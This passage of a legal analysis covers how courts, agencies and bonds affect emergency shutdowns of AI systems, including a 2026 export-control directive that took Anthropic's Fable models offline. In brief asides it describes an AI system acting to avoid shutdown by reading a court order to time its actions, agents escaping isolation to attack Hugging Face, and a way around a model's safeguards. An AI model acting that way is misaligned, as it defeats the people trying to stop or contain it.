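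A private developer would take a greater risk by getting around an injunction. A court ordered Apple to let app makers send customers to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the judge held it in contempt. The Ninth Circuit upheld that finding, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the company's conduct. A developer that obeyed an order to keep a system running, but slowed it until it was useless, would raise the same question.

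### Are courts too slow for AI?

Courts have taken much longer to settle the big legal questions about AI. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that they are too slow to govern AI at all. Wilf-Townsend cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The New York Times case alone had produced more than 1,300 filings by May 2026 and was still far from a trial court decision. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue roughly doubled to almost $20 billion. Over about the same period, the Times case went from filing 1,082, about Microsoft's output logs, to filing 1,266, about the rules for questioning an expert witness.

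He thinks delay changes the outcome. While a case drags on, companies invest in the technology and build it into their businesses. A judge is then reluctant to rule in a way that would wreck an industry, even if the law would have supported that ruling three years earlier.

This mostly concerns final decisions, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence from emergency requests. Wilf-Townsend himself notes that Anthropic quickly won a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department and would have suffered for a long time without one. An interim order matters more when the final decision is slow, because the parties have to live with it for longer. For example, LinkedIn formally won its case against hiQ, but the order it was fighting had already outlasted hiQ's business.

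His point about investment applies to shutdowns too. Hospitals and companies that have used a system for years can show a judge far more harm from losing it than they could have in its first month, so a developer that delays a shutdown weakens its own legal position. But once the system is off, customers move to other models, and within months few will still need a restart badly enough to go to court for one. Wilf-Townsend concludes that nobody can tell in advance who will benefit from the delay. In a shutdown dispute, as in the animal cases, delay favors the side that already has what it wants, and the first interim order often decides which side that is.

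He suggests that lawmakers adopt procedures to speed up AI cases, rely more on regulators and independent auditors, and write clearer liability rules. He also thinks judges could move faster with their existing powers.

### How far the comparisons carry

Long delays attract attention, so these cases probably make them look more common than they are. Few people heard about Brunell's request, which a judge refused within a day. Still, judges in these cases were most willing to freeze a decision when its effects would be irreversible and the danger seemed to be contained. The cases of the ostriches and Happy the elephant met both conditions. Shutting down an AI system would meet the first condition only if the model's weights were deleted.

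hiQ's case is an important exception. LinkedIn could have restored hiQ's access at any time, but Chen found irreparable harm anyway, because hiQ might not survive the wait. The judge looked at whether the plaintiff could recover, and paid little attention to whether the defendant could undo its decision. A startup that would run out of money in a month could therefore describe even the most reversible shutdown as irreparable.

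Containment is harder to compare between ostriches and AI systems. Anyone can check that an ostrich is behind a fence, so a court can be reasonably comfortable leaving it there. A plaintiff in an AI case would probably propose similar containment, such as running the system without internet access, for a few approved customers, under constant monitoring. A judge with only an afternoon to decide might find that compromise very attractive, and it could be right for a system with a narrow, well-understood fault. But the isolation might fail. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face.

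None of these cases involved a danger that could grow a hundredfold in a day or respond to the lawsuit. An interim order is normally public, and it often gives the date when it expires or when the judge will reconsider it. An AI system acting to avoid shutdown could read the order and find out how long it had.

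## When the government orders the shutdown: emergency powers and sovereign immunity

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline without asking a judge. A customer sued, but the government lifted its order before any court ruled on it. In an emergency, the Constitution lets officials act first and hold a hearing later. It is less clear which statute lets them switch off an AI system, and they might use some of the same powers to keep one running.

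### The directive of June 12

The times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and two Anthropic posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
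| June 11, night | Amazon shows officials a way around the safeguards |
| June 12, morning | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, by one official's account, and fail |
| 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
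| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable returns worldwide |

The 90 minutes began with a phone call, and the letter arrived almost three hours after the deadline. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national could use either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg News saw.

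Lutnick meant the order to shut the model down completely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that evening and said the order meant the company couldn't have the model out. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

This was very fast for a government, but too slow for the quickest danger in the first section's hacking example. A system that controlled 100 accounts at 1 p.m. and doubled that number every hour would have controlled about 51,000 by 10 p.m., five times as many as the developer could repair. No court contributed to the delay, and about half of the nine hours passed before Anthropic had a legally binding order.

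The ban ended through negotiation. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem, but the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, told them the changes weren't good enough, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic made further fixes, and one agency head after another approved them. The company says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

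Anthropic, which had disputed the danger from the start, later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable. If that is right, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people because of a capability that was also available in competing models.

The directive also cut off people trying to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. A better order would let a small, named group keep studying the model in isolation.

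### The customer that went to court

Anthropic complied with the directive and did not sue. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the directive. Legion depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. It said it would also seek an order suspending the directive while the case was pending, and it described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Like hiQ, Legion was a small company that could claim it might not survive until the case was decided.

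Anthropic restored access to Fable eight days after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case shows that a shutdown order can lead a business to sue within two weeks, but not how a judge would have treated the suit.

Even if Legion had won quickly, the models might have stayed off. A court could have suspended the directive, but Anthropic would then have been allowed, not required, to restore its models. A developer that agrees with the government that its system is dangerous can leave the system off even if a court suspends the order. The customer would need a second claim, against the developer, to force a restart.

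Mowshowitz guessed at the time that Anthropic would probably have won if it had persuaded a judge to consider its arguments. But he thought a lawsuit would have ended most hope of a political settlement, and the White House might have taken it as a declaration of war. A person familiar with the events told Axios that companies would not dare cross the White House after this. Developers depend on the government for contracts, licenses and goodwill, so they may sue over a shutdown less often than their customers do. That would lower the risk of delay, but it would also mean that the party best informed to challenge a mistaken or vindictive order might not do so.

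### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The constitutional rule for emergencies comes from *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). Chicago's health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered spoiled, so that it could be destroyed. The company refused and sued, arguing that the city owed it a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy food that was unfit to eat without a prior hearing. The owner could sue the officials afterward, and they would then have to show that the food had been bad.

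The company had a good argument that the city could wait, because the poultry was frozen and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. The Court answered that it was largely up to the legislature to decide whether a hearing should come first. The city was allowed to destroy the goods, which is more than the government would need to do to shut down an AI system.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) applied the same idea to a whole business. A federal law let inspectors halt a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened serious and imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask the Interior Department for temporary relief, and the department had to answer within five days. The halt expired after 30 days unless the department held a hearing at the site. A trial court thought this gave operators too little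 protection. The Supreme Court reversed because the need for speed justified halting a mine before a hearing, and the law set specific standards for doing so and provided a prompt hearing afterward.

So a company would have a weak argument against an AI shutdown order if it objected only to the lack of a hearing beforehand, but a better one if it never got a hearing at all. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and set no date for a review.

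An official who wants to stop an AI system still needs a law that permits it, because neither ruling itself gives officials that power. An ordinance authorized the Chicago inspectors, and Congress authorized the mine inspectors.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Aviation law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to issue a binding order at once, with or without notice, when its head decides that an emergency requires immediate action. The agency must then promptly begin a proceeding to examine the problem. Anyone with a substantial interest has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

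The FAA used this power against the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air jet crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. On March 13, the agency barred American airlines from flying the plane anywhere and everyone from flying it in US airspace, except for special flights without passengers. It cited new satellite data and evidence from the second crash site that linked the two accidents. The order took effect immediately and lasted 20 months.

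No court delayed the FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing recommended grounding its whole fleet the same day, though the crisis eventually cost it more than $20 billion. The FAA was slow to act. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but the agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, and European regulators grounded it one day before.

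Grounding every 737 MAX made sense because they all had the same flawed software, and stopping every copy of a misbehaving AI model makes sense for the same reason. But the FAA already had the legal power, the technical staff and experience investigating crashes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department was enforcing trade rules against a company that disputed the danger, and it had only a few hours to decide who was right.

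### Which law would support an AI shutdown?

Lutnick relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. A department normally has to publish a proposed rule and collect comments before adopting it, but the Commerce Department can avoid this by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

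The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that either was enough. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer without seeing the weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

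The government's best argument is that a foreign laboratory could copy much of Fable's ability by asking it enough questions and training a new model on the answers, a process called distillation. Access to Fable would then look more like a transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that programmers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that the dangerous answers themselves are controlled technology. But he points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

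Even if the directive was lawful, export controls are a poor way to shut down an AI system, because they restrict who may receive a technology and do not require anyone to stop running it. Lutnick's letter shut down Fable only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could check might have kept serving Americans, and any developer could keep a dangerous model running internally with American staff. The letter would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because an American company was running them in its own tests.

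The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used the Act to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it may be better suited than export controls to restricting remote access to a model. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and a runaway system built in California is not obviously a foreign threat. The Supreme Court recently struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the Act, so judges may be wary of another novel use.

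The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that the government could in theory use the Act to give scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order developers that didn't meet them to put different work first. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use. The Act was written to increase production, and a judge might be reluctant to let the government use it to stop some production. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September.

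The same memo, written before these disputes, ranks export controls and the Defense Production Act among the most promising existing powers over frontier AI, but concludes that existing law cannot support a complete licensing system. A single emergency stop is a smaller task than licensing, but the June directive shows that even this requires stretching existing law considerably.

### What AI laws add

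Most laws written for AI do not fill this gap. Of the forty instruments Perez surveyed across the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system. American state laws mainly require developers to report, assess or disclose risks, and do not let an official interrupt a system. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, but Perez objects that such provisions rarely specify who may do so, or when.

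Ten days before the Fable directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary process for testing new models before release, and its section on frontier models says that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to the system the order had disclaimed, with even less process. This is a fair political criticism but a weaker legal one, because the order declined to create a new power but did not forbid the Commerce Department to use one that Congress had already granted. The order does not support the department's legal position either. Perez notes that its only firm enforcement provision tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

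The European Union has a more direct power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers that refuse up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission normally has to hear the provider first, but it can skip this if the matter is too urgent. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

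This is a much clearer legal basis than Lutnick had, but it has a similar gap. Withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop the developer from running it in its own offices, especially if those offices are in California. The fines are also a slow way to deal with a company that ignores an urgent request.

### What sovereign immunity blocks

Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue a government without its consent, but the US government has already consented to most suits that would seek to delay an official shutdown.

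Immunity mainly blocks claims for money. Congress allows some claims over federal employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy or judgment, and a decision to stop a dangerous AI system would almost certainly count as one. A hospital that lost millions because officials withdrew a harmless model would probably get nothing from the government. It could argue that the government took its property and owed it compensation, but courts rarely accept that argument when the government issued a safety order.

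A plaintiff who wants to stop a shutdown asks for a court order, not money. Since 1976, the Administrative Procedure Act has waived immunity for suits against federal agencies and officials that seek "relief other than money damages". The Act also lets a court overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, and suspend the decision while the case continues. The companies that blocked the drilling moratorium in 2010 sued under the Act.

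One exception covers Lutnick's directive. U.S. Code section 4821(a) exempts the government's export control functions from that whole chapter, including the waiver of immunity, the usual grounds for overturning a decision and the courts' power to suspend one. Legion would have had to show that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or acted without any statutory authority, not just that the directive was arbitrary.

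Courts sometimes hear such claims. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed an export control decision that Congress had made final, because the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers. But in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass" that rarely succeeds. Legion claimed that the directive exceeded the export control statute, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A government that fears delay therefore has a reason to choose export controls, even though they are poorly suited to a shutdown, because few federal powers are as quick to use or as hard to challenge.

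The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to states, so if California ordered a shutdown, a company would probably rely on *Ex parte Young* (1908). In that case, railroad shareholders sued over Minnesota's limits on rates, and the Supreme Court held that a federal court could stop the state's attorney general from enforcing an unconstitutional law. Formally, the suit was not against the state, because an official enforcing such a law has no lawful authority. This route works only for violations of federal law, so a company that thought California had violated state law would have to go to a California court.

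Sovereign immunity can even make a delay more likely. When it prevents a plaintiff from recovering a financial loss from the government, some federal courts treat that loss as irreparable. The hospital in the earlier example could therefore argue that it needed an order now because it could not claim damages later. The judge would still have to weigh the hospital's loss against the danger, but the hospital would have shown irreparable harm, which commercial plaintiffs often fail to do.

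Sovereign immunity does not by itself protect a private developer. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable on its own, Legion could have sued it like any other supplier. A company that obeys an official order may have other defenses, but it cannot claim the government's immunity merely because it agrees with the government about the risk.

### Anthropic's suit against the Defense Department

Anthropic did go to court over the supply chain label the government gave it before the Fable directive. The dispute began when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for every lawful purpose. The government applied the label under two statutes, so the company had to challenge it in two different courts (Anthropic, 2026). It filed both cases on March 9.

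| Date (2026) | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic | |
| April 8 | | Refuses to suspend the label |
| Late August | Rules for Anthropic | |
| September 25 | | Rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed within a week. Lin's injunction was narrow. It restored the situation as of February 27 and left the government free to do anything that had been lawful then, including choosing not to buy Claude for the Pentagon. Lin made the ruling final in August.

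The government had already narrowed its ban on defense contractors doing business with Anthropic. Its lawyers conceded in court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. A suit can therefore limit an emergency measure before a judge rules, because government lawyers have to explain what the measure means.

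The D.C. Circuit was much more cautious. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as MeriTalk quotes it, against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court left the label in force but promised a quick decision because it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The court heard the case in May and decided it in September, so even the expedited case took more than six months from start to finish.

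Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The two courts applied different statutes, so their rulings do not formally conflict. But CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains that contractors now know less about what can make them a security risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

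Courts therefore give considerable deference to an official who invokes national security, but the official can still lose. Lin's rulings were based on retaliation and weak evidence, and officials who shut down a system while it was attacking hospitals would have neither problem. They could also use the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in April, which would be even stronger if lives were at stake instead of procurement. Officials are most likely to lose quickly if they have publicly attacked the developer and then cannot explain the danger. The same administration may face a real emergency a few months later, and a judge will remember the first case when weighing its claims.

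### Orders to keep a system running

The government could instead oppose a shutdown, for example if the military relied on a model that its developer had come to consider dangerous.

On February 24, 2026, before the Pentagon turned to the supply chain label, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that he would use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that whether the Act allows this depends on what the government demands. The government's power to have its orders for an existing product filled first is well established. Whether it could make a company remove contractual limits on how customers use the model is less clear. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards would be the hardest to defend, because it looks like a demand for a new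 product.

On this analysis, an order to keep a current model running would be one of the government's stronger demands, because the product already exists and the government would only be asking for more of it. The president's power to allocate services is broad, though largely untested, and disobeying an order under the Act is a crime.

By default, the regulations let a company reject a government order for a service it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. A developer that had already withdrawn a model for everyone could try to use this exception, but one that had given a month's notice would still be supplying the model if the order arrived during that month. In an emergency, a developer that doubted the government would agree to a shutdown would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to shut the system down before discussing it with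 officials.

A developer that abruptly switched off a model the military needs, even for good safety reasons, could face consequences later. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon may treat a supplier as a risk if the supplier might interfere with such a model. The shutdown would give officials much firmer evidence of that risk than they had against Anthropic.

If the order to continue came first, the developer would have to be the one asking a court to act quickly. Rozenshtein thinks the developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. The system would keep running until a judge granted one.

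## Injunction bonds and expedited appeals

If a judge forbids a shutdown, the developer can ask a higher court to lift the order. The developer may later recover some of its losses from an injunction bond, a sum the plaintiff pledges in return for the order. A bond can cover wasted computing or lost business, but not a catastrophe. A fast appeal might prevent one, and American courts have occasionally finished an appeal overnight.

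### What the plaintiff pledges

Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge may grant a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction "only if the movant gives security". The judge sets the security at the amount they consider proper to cover the other side's costs and damages if the order proves wrong. The plaintiff usually buys a guarantee for that amount from an insurer, called a surety, for an annual fee. *Preserving Preliminary Relief* (Robertson, 2026) cites a 1974 estimate that the fee was about $20 a year per $1,000 guaranteed. State courts have similar rules.

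The wording sounds mandatory, but appeals courts disagree about how much freedom it leaves judges. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, treats a bond as almost compulsory, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lets a judge set the amount at zero.

The federal government never has to post an injunction bond. The usual explanation is that a bond protects against plaintiffs who can't pay, and the Treasury can pay. But if a court granted the Commerce Department an interim order under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, and later found it unjustified, the developer would have no bond to collect from, and sovereign immunity would probably defeat a separate claim for damages.

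A bond pays out only if the developer is found to have had the right to do what the order forbade. Courts generally don't decide that until final judgment, which took more than five years in the hiQ case. A plaintiff normally can't avoid liability on the bond by dropping the suit after getting the delay, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 214 Injunctions*.

### The most a developer can recover

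The amount of the bond matters because it usually limits what the developer can recover, and without a bond the developer gets nothing. The best-known statement of this rule is a footnote in the Supreme Court's *W. R. Grace & Co. v. Rubber Workers* (1983), which says that a party injured by a mistaken injunction "has no action for damages in the absence of a bond". In that case, the company had agreed with federal officials to protect women's jobs during layoffs, which conflicted with the seniority rules in its union contract. A trial court sided with the company, which then laid off men with more seniority. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court held that the company owed the men compensation.

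The limit can be expensive for a company that comes to the first hearing unprepared. In the Third Circuit's *Sprint Communications Company L.P. v. CAT Communications International, Inc.* (2003), Sprint complained that customers of CAT, a small telephone company, were making unpaid long-distance calls on Sprint's network. A judge ordered CAT to block the calls, and Sprint posted a $250,000 bond. CAT had argued that blocking would be costly but offered no evidence, so the judge called the cost "mere conjecture".

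CAT said the charges later passed $2.7 million. A second judge dissolved the injunction after almost two years and raised the bond to $4.95 million to cover them. The appeals court reversed the increase because Sprint had accepted the injunction believing it risked no more than $250,000. A developer that wants a realistic bond therefore needs an estimate of its losses ready for the first hearing, when its staff may be busy containing the system.

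The exception for malicious prosecution might apply to a lawsuit filed only to delay a system's shutdown, but the developer would have to prove that motive.

Judges do set very large bonds when the losses are easy to measure. In 2006 the drug company Apotex began selling a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix while the patent was in dispute. A court stopped the sales and set the bond at $400 million, a tenth of what Apotex had asked for, according to *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*. Plaintiffs sometimes lose the whole bond. An opinion by Judge David R. Thompson describes how Nintendo forfeited $15 million to Galoob, a toy company it had accused of copyright infringement.

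Government agencies can also collect on injunction bonds. In *State of Alabama Siegelman v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Alabama won an injunction against the agency, but an appeals court dissolved it. The trial judge then excused Alabama from paying on its bond, but the appeals court sent the case back to determine how much the state owed. A state that wrongly delayed a federal AI shutdown could also have to pay on its bond.

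### The price of a ten-day delay

Suppose a court forbids a shutdown for ten days. The developer spends $2 million a day guarding the system and repairing what it damages, and eventually wins the case. The table compares a bond that matches the loss with a nominal one, if the surety charges 2% a year, as in Robertson's old estimate.

| | $20 million bond | $1,000 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss | $20 million | $20 million |
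| Amount it recovers | $20 million | $1,000 |
| Loss it has to bear | None | $19,999,000 |
| Plaintiff's fee for one year | $400,000 | $20 |

If the order lasted another ten days and the judge left the bond unchanged, even the larger bond would cover only half the loss.

The bond also affects who sues. Let *B* be the bond, *f* the surety's fee as a share of it, *p* the chance that the plaintiff will eventually lose the whole sum, and *G* what the delay is worth to the plaintiff. Leaving aside lawyers' fees, the plaintiff gains from asking for the order when

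*G* > (*f* + *p*)*B*

A plaintiff with a 60% chance of losing would expect to pay $12.4 million under the larger bond and $620 under the smaller one. If ten more days of service were worth $5 million to the plaintiff, it would seek the order only under the smaller bond. A large bond can therefore discourage a weak suit brought to delay a shutdown.

But the formula assumes that the plaintiff can raise the money. A startup with $3 million in the bank would have to give up even with a 90% chance of winning, because no sensible surety would guarantee $20 million for it without collateral. Its expected payment would be only $2.4 million, less than the delay is worth to it. A company with billions in the bank could go ahead with a very weak case. If it had a 90% chance of losing and the delay was worth $30 million to it, it would expect to pay $18.4 million, still less than the value of the delay.

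If the ten days also carry a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion, or 50 times the larger bond of $20 million. That bond would cover 0.02% of the damage if the disaster happened. Only a party that the court has wrongly restrained can claim on the bond, so the money would go to the developer, and the victims would have to sue somebody else.

The bond could even be smallest when the system is most dangerous to the public. Under Rule 65(c), the bond is based on the losses of the party that has to obey the order. A developer forced to keep a popular model running would still collect subscription fees, so on paper the delay might cost it nothing. The developer could ask the judge to count the damages it might owe if the model harmed people, but it would have to estimate them that afternoon.

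In an ordinary dispute about a service, a bond can settle whether the service continues. Sidley's *To Bond Or Not To Bond* describes a seller that wanted to cancel services to a possibly insolvent business buyer. The seller accepted an injunction on condition that the buyer posted a reasonable bond. That arrangement would suit an AI developer worried about unpaid bills, but it would be a very bad deal if the developer's concern were a cyberattack.

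A bond from the developer would be more useful. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) mentions a "no-injunction bond", which the defendant posts so that the judge doesn't need to grant an injunction. The developer could shut the system down immediately and post a bond to cover its customers' losses if a court later sided with them. The bond would not save a startup customer that would collapse before the case ended, unless the startup received some of the money early. But it could compensate other customers and leave the developer free to prevent harm that money can't repair.

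Bray's main argument also favors the developer. He thinks the chief purpose of a preliminary injunction is to preserve the court's options, for instance by stopping someone from tearing down a disputed house. Deleting a model's weights would take away the court's options in the same way, but shutting the model down would not.

### Bonds in public-interest cases

Judges often waive the bond or set a token one when a charity or an individual challenges the government. In March 2025, President Trump tried to change this with a memorandum to federal agencies. *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* told agencies to ask for security equal to the government's potential costs whenever they could show that an injunction would cost money. It also told them to argue that a plaintiff who failed to comply with the rule should lose the injunction.

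Judges largely refused the government's requests for security. *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* (Overley, 2025) comes closest to a count, reviewing about 140 lawsuits filed against the administration by the end of that month. The Justice Department had asked for security in nearly 20 of them, including $32 million in an immigration case brought by nonprofits. In the rulings so far, judges had set amounts between zero and $100 per suing state. One judge set the bond at $0 although the government had not asked for one.

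That tally is early and covers only cases against the government, so it can't give a rate for public-interest cases in general. Some nonprofits have to post bonds. Overley mentions a $10,000 bond that an appeals court upheld in 2010 against a group fighting logging in national forests. In a case about construction in the Arizona desert, the court set a $50,000 bond, and both sides appealed the amount, according to Quimbee's *Save Our Sonoran, Inc. v. Flowers*.

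In May 2025 the House then passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped courts from using contempt to enforce an injunction if the plaintiff had given no security. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled against a revised version, and the clause did not become law. A month after the House vote, the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions directly in *Trump v. CASA*. Robertson thinks this removed the need to use bonds for the same purpose.

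Overley quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, who supported the memorandum because a bond "deters frivolous lawsuits". Robertson objects that high bonds also deter people with good cases but little money, and would turn protection from unlawful government action into a privilege for the rich. The startup in the example above would have that problem.

A group that challenged a government shutdown order on behalf of an AI system would probably have to post little or no bond, particularly if it relied on constitutional rights. It would have a weaker argument for a waiver in a case against a private developer, because judges have waived bonds largely to let people challenge the state. But a judge in California could still waive the bond or set it too low to deter anyone.

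### Getting the order lifted

A developer that fears a catastrophe needs the order lifted more than it needs compensation from the bond. Its options for getting the order lifted depend on the kind of order the judge issued.

A federal restraining order granted without notice can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it only once, by the same period, unless the other side agrees to more. The developer can ask the same judge to dissolve the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. Appealing is harder, and the Justice Department's manual says a restraining order "is not appealable", because it is supposed to expire before an appeals court could do much about it.

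The Supreme Court has made exceptions by treating some restraining orders as preliminary injunctions, which a party can appeal. It did so in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), where the order had outlasted the time limit, and in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), where the order was still within the limit after one extension. In the 2025 case, a judge ordered the government on March 10 to restore teacher-training grants. The Supreme Court suspended the order 25 days later, partly because the government probably couldn't get the money back and the judge had required no bond. An order issued without a bond may therefore be easier to overturn.

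A developer could argue that if a danger doubles every hour, even a one-day restraining order decides the whole case and should be open to appeal. Some appeals courts would probably accept this argument, but making it would take time.

A party can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. Since the appeal itself usually takes months, the developer would also ask for a stay pending appeal, which suspends the injunction in the meantime. It normally has to ask the trial judge first, unless that is impracticable. The test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which Jean Marc Nken, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. A court asks four questions:

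- Has the party asking for the stay made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
- Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay substantially injure the other parties?
- What does the public interest require?

The first two questions matter most. If the government opposes the stay, the last two merge, because its interest is supposed to be the public's.

A stay can give the winner of an appeal most of what it wants long before the ruling. A trial judge in Oregon restricted federal agents' use of tear gas and pepper balls against protesters outside an immigration building. The Ninth Circuit's *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026) recounts that the appeals court suspended the injunction, which freed the agents from the restrictions before the final decision. The court heard arguments in July and threw out the injunction in November.

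A party asking for a stay has to be specific about the harm. In the D.C. Circuit's *Kingdom v. Trump* (2026), the federal prison service said that an injunction would interfere with safety and security in its prisons. The court replied that "generalized assertions of injury" do not justify a stay. A developer that told an appeals court only that its model was unsafe could get the same reply. It would do better with logs of an attack in progress and a sworn statement from an engineer about how quickly the attack was spreading.

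Deciding whether to grant a stay takes time, so an appeals court can first grant an administrative stay, a short pause that gives the judges time to read the papers. The court can grant one within hours, without assessing who is likely to win. In *United States v. Texas* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that courts should not let administrative stays continue in place of a ruling on the stay request.

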